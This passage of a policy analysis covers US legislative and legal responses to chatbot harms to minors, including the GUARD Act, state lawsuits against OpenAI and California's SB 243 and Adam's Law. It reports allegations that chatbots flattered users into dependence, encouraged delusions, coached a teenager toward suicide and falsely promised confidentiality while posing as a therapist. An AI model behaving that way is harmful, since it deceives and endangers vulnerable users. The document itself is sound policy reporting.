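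*Their teenage sons died by suicide*, from The Public's Radio, reports that OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI told NPR they were redesigning their chatbots to make them safer. Character.AI went furthest, and later in 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) quotes the company as calling this step "extraordinary". By then Character.AI also faced lawsuits, questions from the FTC and the prospect of new laws, so one can't credit the hearing alone for the change.

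Little in the hearing points to Hill's reporting. Raine's written testimony doesn't mention her, and two of the three parents came to talk about a different company. Lima-Strong (2025), in *US Senate Hearing On ‘Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots’*, attributed the senators' interest to "a spate of recent reporting", of which the Reuters report on Meta was probably the most important part. Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chairs the subcommittee, had opened an investigation of Meta the day after it appeared. At the hearing Senator Katie Britt brought up chatbots' "sensual" conversations with minors, according to Alabama Political Reporter's *Sen. Britt discusses dangers of AI chatbots in Senate Judiciary subcommittee* (2025), and "sensual" was the word in Meta's rules.

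### The GUARD Act

In October 2025 Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act. The bill would ban companies from providing minors with AI companions. *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office, describes these as chatbots that simulate relationships or emotional interactions. Every chatbot would have to tell users that it is not human and has no professional credentials. Companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicited them to harm themselves or others.

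The most disputed requirement is age verification. The Fulcrum's *Senate Committee advances bill banning AI companions for children* (2026) reports that the bill would require checks for all chatbots. A company can't identify its users under 18 without checking everyone else too. An adult who wanted to ask ChatGPT about depression or an abusive husband would have to prove their age first, and some would choose not to ask or would lack the documents to do so. This is also a free speech problem, because the check would restrict adults' access to information they have a right to read.

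The sponsors' replies deal with only part of this. The bill calls for "privacy-preserving" checks, according to IAPP's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*, and Hawley called it "common sense" and targeted. A well-designed check could confirm that someone is over 18 without giving the chatbot company a name or a birth date. That would help with privacy, but it wouldn't help adults who can't pass the check or don't trust it. Blumenthal argued that Congress had already learned from social media not to trust companies to regulate themselves, according to his office's *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved by Senate Judiciary*. This is a good argument for a law, but it doesn't show that the law should include universal age checks.

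Civil liberties and privacy groups also call the bill's language too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. If the bill defines a companion as any chatbot that can respond with sympathy, teenagers could lose a homework helper. A narrower definition that covers only products sold as companions would miss ChatGPT, which Adam Raine first used for schoolwork and later as a confidant, though the criminal penalties for soliciting self-harm might still apply. For adults, the bill mainly offers a notice that the chatbot isn't human. That would probably have done little for Brooks, because he was mistaken about mathematics, not about whether the chatbot was human.

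In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues against both age verification and blanket bans. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms, which would leave more teenagers with access to useful tools. But parental controls only work if parents know they need them, and the Raines did not.

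The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act on 30 April 2026, as parents of children who had died or harmed themselves watched. Hawley spoke there about the death of Garcia's son, a case that predates Hill's stories. PYMNTS's *Unanimous Senate Judiciary Committee Advances GUARD Act* (2026) reported in May that the full Senate had not scheduled a vote, and none appears to have taken place by early December.

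Several other bills compete with it. Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act in June, which would set rules on child safety, privacy and parental control, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). A bill from Andy Kim and Jon Husted would require parental safeguards and bar chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children, as News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) reported in July. Mullin (2026) opposes another bill, the CHATBOT Act, on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*.

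The House passed a package of child online safety measures by a large majority on 29 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). Several senators called the package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, before a Senate committee advanced four proposals on 5 August, some of which dealt with chatbots. The committee approved one of the four, the Kids Online Safety Act, unanimously, but Hagen (2026) reported in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* that the two chambers still had to settle their differences.

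### The states go to court

State attorneys general could sue under existing law. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026 under consumer protection law, and OpenAI moved the case to federal court. In September a federal judge in Fort Pierce sent it back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The ruling did not decide whether Florida's claims have merit.

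On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They share outside lawyers, and long passages of their complaints are identical, but each state filed in its own courts. As Bernard and Hendrix point out, nine state courts may now consider many of the same claims in parallel. No single judge oversees the states' suits, as one does the families' cases in California, so courts could reach different outcomes on much the same facts.

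The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, helped with violence and suicide, and gave dangerous medical advice. They cite OpenAI's age ratings of 12+ and 13+ for its app, and a pledge of computing power for safety research that they say it didn't keep. They also allege that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitations of human emotion to make users dependent, and that it collected children's data without proper consent. Iowa has a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

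This approach avoids the hardest part of the Raines' case, which is proving that ChatGPT's design contributed to Adam's death. A state suing over deception generally has to show that a company made a misleading claim about something that mattered to consumers, but usually not that the claim injured anyone. If OpenAI had told parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers while knowing that GPT-4o failed about a quarter of its tests on self-harm instructions in longer conversations, the claim could be deceptive even if no teenager had died.

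The states must identify what OpenAI promised and prove that it was misleading. A court may find a word like "safe" too vague to count as a promise, but an age rating is easier to test. States that accuse OpenAI of unfair practices, as well as deceptive ones, will often have to show substantial harm or a risk of it, which brings back some of the argument about causation. States seeking refunds would also need to connect them to money that consumers spent.

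OpenAI's main defence against the Raines, that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death, is much less useful against a deception claim. A better defence is that the company disclosed the dangers itself. It acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and in October it published estimates of how many users show signs of crisis. Those disclosures should help OpenAI defend what it told the public afterwards. They could hurt its defence of earlier statements if the states can show that it already knew of the dangers when it made them.

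Character.AI provides a simpler example of a broken promise. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and offered its users' private conversations for sale along with its models. About 40 attorneys general objected. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist and told testers, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." The company might argue that this was a fictional character talking, but showing that the statement was false wouldn't require proof that it led to a suicide or a psychosis.

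Hill's influence on the state suits is hard to establish. The complaints' allegations about sycophancy, delusions and ignored internal warnings cover much of what she and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported in November 2025, and the states' lawyers may well have used that reporting. But by October 2026 the lawyers could have found the same material in dozens of private complaints and in OpenAI's own publications. Bernard and Hendrix suggest that a more immediate reason for the timing was Meta's August settlement with state attorneys general over similar claims about children and social media, which gave the states a legal strategy that had just worked.

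## California's companion chatbot law, SB 243

California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 13 October 2025, deals specifically with companion chatbots, whereas the states suing OpenAI rely on consumer laws that long predate chatbots. The California law sets rules for how companies must respond when a user mentions suicide, adds some protections for children, and lets people sue if a violation injures them.

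### Which chatbots the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that converses in ordinary language, gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". A chatbot can meet those needs by showing human-like features and sustaining a relationship across conversations.

The law excludes three kinds of product:

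- bots used only for work such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance
- video game characters that talk only about the game and can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sex
- voice-controlled speakers that don't sustain a relationship or give replies likely to stir emotions

Character.AI easily meets the definition. Its characters have names and personalities, users return to them for months, and none of the exclusions fits.

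ChatGPT is a less obvious case, but a user like Adam Raine, who confided in it for months, was probably using a companion chatbot in the legal sense. The definition depends on what a system can do, not how the company markets it. ChatGPT's memory helps it sustain a relationship, and the exclusion for productivity tools covers only bots that people use for nothing else. When TechNet and other trade groups opposed the bill, they complained that the definition included general-purpose models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 300* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, states that ChatGPT and Gemini "can also be companion chatbots". A committee's opinion doesn't bind a court, but OpenAI would struggle to show that lawmakers meant to leave ChatGPT out.

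### What companies have to do

Most of the law took effect on 1 January 2026. The effective date listed by the privacy group EPIC, 1 July 2027, applies only to the annual reports.

SB 243 requires a company to say clearly that its chatbot isn't human, but only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking it was. Most ChatGPT users know it is AI, so OpenAI may rarely have to give adults this notice.

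Under SB 243, a company can't let its companion chatbot talk to anyone, adult or child, unless it maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the company must publish details of it online. The law sets no standard for how well the protocol must work. OpenAI says ChatGPT repeatedly told Adam to seek help, so a rule requiring only referrals might have changed little for him.

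SB 243 gives companies extra duties when they know that a user is under 18. They must tell the user that the chatbot is AI, then repeat this and suggest a break at least every three hours in a continuing conversation. They must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. Written sexual role-play can fall outside this rule, although it was central to Megan Garcia's complaint about Character.AI. The law doesn't require companies to check ages, so a 15-year-old who claims to be 30 may get none of these protections. But companies must warn all users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

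Starting on 1 July 2027, companies must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. They must also describe their protocols for responding to suicidal users and for stopping the chatbot from discussing suicide with them. The office will publish the data. A high number of referrals could mean that many users were in distress or that the company was good at detecting distress, so comparisons between companies will need care.

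### Suing under the law

SB 243 includes a private right of action, which lets an injured person sue without waiting for the state. A successful plaintiff can get a court order, legal fees and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

Suppose a company knows that a user is 15 but never tells her that she is talking to AI, and doesn't send the reminders due three and six hours into a seven-hour conversation. If a court counts these as three violations and finds that they injured her, she is entitled to at least $3,000. She would get $3,000 if her therapy cost $800, but $12,000 if it cost $12,000. The law doesn't explain how to count violations, so the company could argue that one conversation is one violation.

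The trade groups warned that companies would face suits over trivial glitches, such as a late reminder. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 243* (2025) explains that a plaintiff needs an "injury in fact", a concrete harm such as self-harm or a worsened mental illness, so a missing notice isn't enough by itself. The committee expected actual damages in such cases to exceed the $1,000 minimum. The minimum could matter more in a class action, a risk that the law firm Crowell & Moring raised in *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies*.

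Plaintiffs who sue under SB 243 don't have to show that a chatbot is a defective product, or even that it is a product. They still have to show that the violation caused their injury, which may be as hard for them as it is for the Raines. If a company failed to offer a hotline number, for example, the plaintiff would have to show that offering it would have helped.

In July 2026, the trade groups wrote that SB 243 had "not yet been fully implemented, interpreted, or enforced". Character.AI went further than the law requires in late 2025, when it ended open-ended conversations for minors. The public will have little data on most companies' compliance until the first reports arrive.

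### How the bill got weaker

Senator Steve Padilla, a San Diego Democrat, introduced the bill in early 2025. It passed the Senate 28–5 in June. In July it was still much stricter than the law Newsom signed.

| Subject | Bill in July 2025 | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is AI | For everyone, at the start and every three hours | For users who might be misled; every three hours for known minors |
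| Encouraging more use | Companies must take reasonable steps to prevent it | No rule |
| Independent audits | Regular, with a public summary | None |
| Annual report | How often users express suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot brings up suicide | Number of crisis referrals, and the company's protocols |
| Video games and smart speakers | No specific exemption | Exempt if they meet certain conditions |

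Many of these changes came in amendments on 4 September. According to the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 243* (2025), the Assembly's amendments "significantly narrow" the bill. The Assembly then passed it 59–1, and the Senate approved the final version 33–3.

The change to the annual report may be the most damaging. The July bill would have required companies to count how often their chatbots brought up suicide, which is close to the figure the Raines rely on. The final law requires them to report only the number of referrals, a figure that OpenAI cites in its defence and that makes a company look responsive.

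The Assembly Judiciary Committee gave a legal reason to change the report. It warned that requiring a count of conversations about suicide might violate the First Amendment, because a federal appeals court had blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated certain kinds of speech. Padilla was willing to refine the wording. The First Amendment concern doesn't explain why the bill dropped the audits, which the trade groups had opposed as expensive.

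The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, withdrew its support and called the amended bill "little more than value signaling" in a letter quoted at length in the California Legislature's September analysis, *SB 243* (2025). The group objected to the exemptions and the loss of audits, and predicted that companies would avoid learning which users were minors. The official list of supporters fell from eight groups in July to three in September. Some of the missing groups may not have turned against the bill. The Transparency Coalition, for example, dropped off the list but thanked Padilla when the bill passed, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla.

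Industry groups thought the bill covered too much, and asked whether a chatbot that runs mock job interviews meets a user's "social needs". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* (2025) says that social needs means belonging, the kind people get from friends, partners and family, and that a mock interview doesn't provide it. This is sensible, but the definition depends on what a chatbot is capable of, and a chatbot that coaches interviews well may also be capable of friendship.

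The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argued that the suicide protocol regulates speech based on its content and is too vague about what companies must do. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243* (2025) explains that a content-based law survives only if it uses the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling purpose. Preventing suicide is plainly compelling, so the EFF's better argument is about vagueness. Safety advocates have reason to share that concern, because a company could publish a weak protocol and claim to have complied. The requirement to tell users that a chatbot is AI is easier to defend, because courts usually let governments require short factual disclosures.

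### The stricter bill that Newsom vetoed

On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm or violence, or of having sexually explicit interactions with them. Child advocates argued that AB 1064 would protect children better than SB 243, according to Route Fifty's *New California law forces chatbots to protect kids’ mental health* (2025).

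Newsom said he supported the bill's aim but feared that its restrictions were broad enough to ban minors from these products altogether. His concern was realistic because users can coax almost any chatbot into a harmful reply, so a cautious company might have shut out teenagers to avoid liability. Supporters saw this weakness as a reason to keep teenagers away until companies could build something safer. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), Newsom promised to work on another bill the following year.

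### Adam's Law

In early 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, introduced a ballot measure on chatbots and children. They dropped it after other child safety and technology groups said the Legislature should handle the matter. Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks then used the measure's framework for SB 1119, which they named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. It passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 64–4, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*, and Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026.

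Adam's Law keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot but adds many more protections for children. The statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, requires companies to use age information from a phone's operating system or app store, or give every user the protections meant for children. From 1 July 2027, the default limits for a child are one hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent can change them. Memory of past conversations is off by default, except for users aged 16 and over if the company has effective safeguards. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from flattering children excessively, expressing romantic interest in them or encouraging them to rely on the chatbot for emotional support.

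When a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, the statute says a company can either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connect the child directly to a crisis line. If the company knows that a child has seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable. This is less strict than Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, which said that companies will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

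Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Families can sue for actual damages, but there is no $1,000 minimum, and emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress. Lawmakers also weakened this bill as it moved through the Legislature. The June version called for annual audits and allowed punitive damages. The final version requires an audit every two years, starting by 2029, and drops punitive damages. OpenAI supported the law.

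Adam's Law may also have created a gap. It deletes SB 243's special duties toward known minors, apparently from 1 January 2027, but most of the replacements start six months later. During those months, if Adam's Law is read on its own, neither law would require companies to remind children to take breaks, though the suicide protocol would still apply.

Neither law does much for someone like Allan Brooks. They don't limit how long adults can use chatbots or protect them from flattery, and SB 243's protocol covers suicide and self-harm but not delusions.

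### Other states and Washington

Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that New York passed a law with similar transparency and safety rules in 2025, before California passed SB 243. New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general, as TechNet wanted California to do.

Federal law could override these state laws. Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI, online safety bills amid free speech concerns* (2025) reports that Padilla raised that concern in July 2025. Two weeks earlier, the US Senate had voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also called for federal legislation to override them, with an exception for child safety. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and the proposed exception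 would fit Adam's Law better than SB 243, which also protects adults.

### What Hill's reporting changed

Padilla introduced SB 243 months before the first of Hill's stories about delusions and suicide, so they can't have inspired it. His statement in support of the bill cited the death of a Florida teenager, Sewell Setzer III, and the statement's wording stayed the same from April to September. In April, the Senate Judiciary Committee based its account of Sewell's death partly on a 2024 article by Kevin Roose, one of Hill's colleagues at the Times.

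One of Hill's earlier stories did help the bill's supporters. When the trade groups objected to covering general-purpose chatbots, the Assembly's privacy committee cited her January 2025 profile of a woman who fell in love with ChatGPT, a good example because ChatGPT wasn't sold as a companion. The committee had other evidence, including research on sycophancy, so ChatGPT might have stayed in the bill without Hill's profile. For its examples of delusions, the committee cited a *Futurism* article published three days before Hill's June story.

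The September analysis cites Hill's story about Adam in a footnote and says in one sentence that ChatGPT coached a teenager to take his own life. Nine days after the story was published, lawmakers weakened the bill with amendments that removed the audits. The story may still have helped the bill pass.

Adam's death had a clearer effect on the 2026 law. Bauer-Kahan called it "a warning" when she promoted the bill, according to the Office of Assemblymember Wicks (2026), and his parents publicly supported the bill. Hill's influence is harder to judge, since the Raines filed their complaint on the day her story appeared. The privacy committee cited another writer's newsletter when it described Adam's case in its July 2026 analysis of SB 300.
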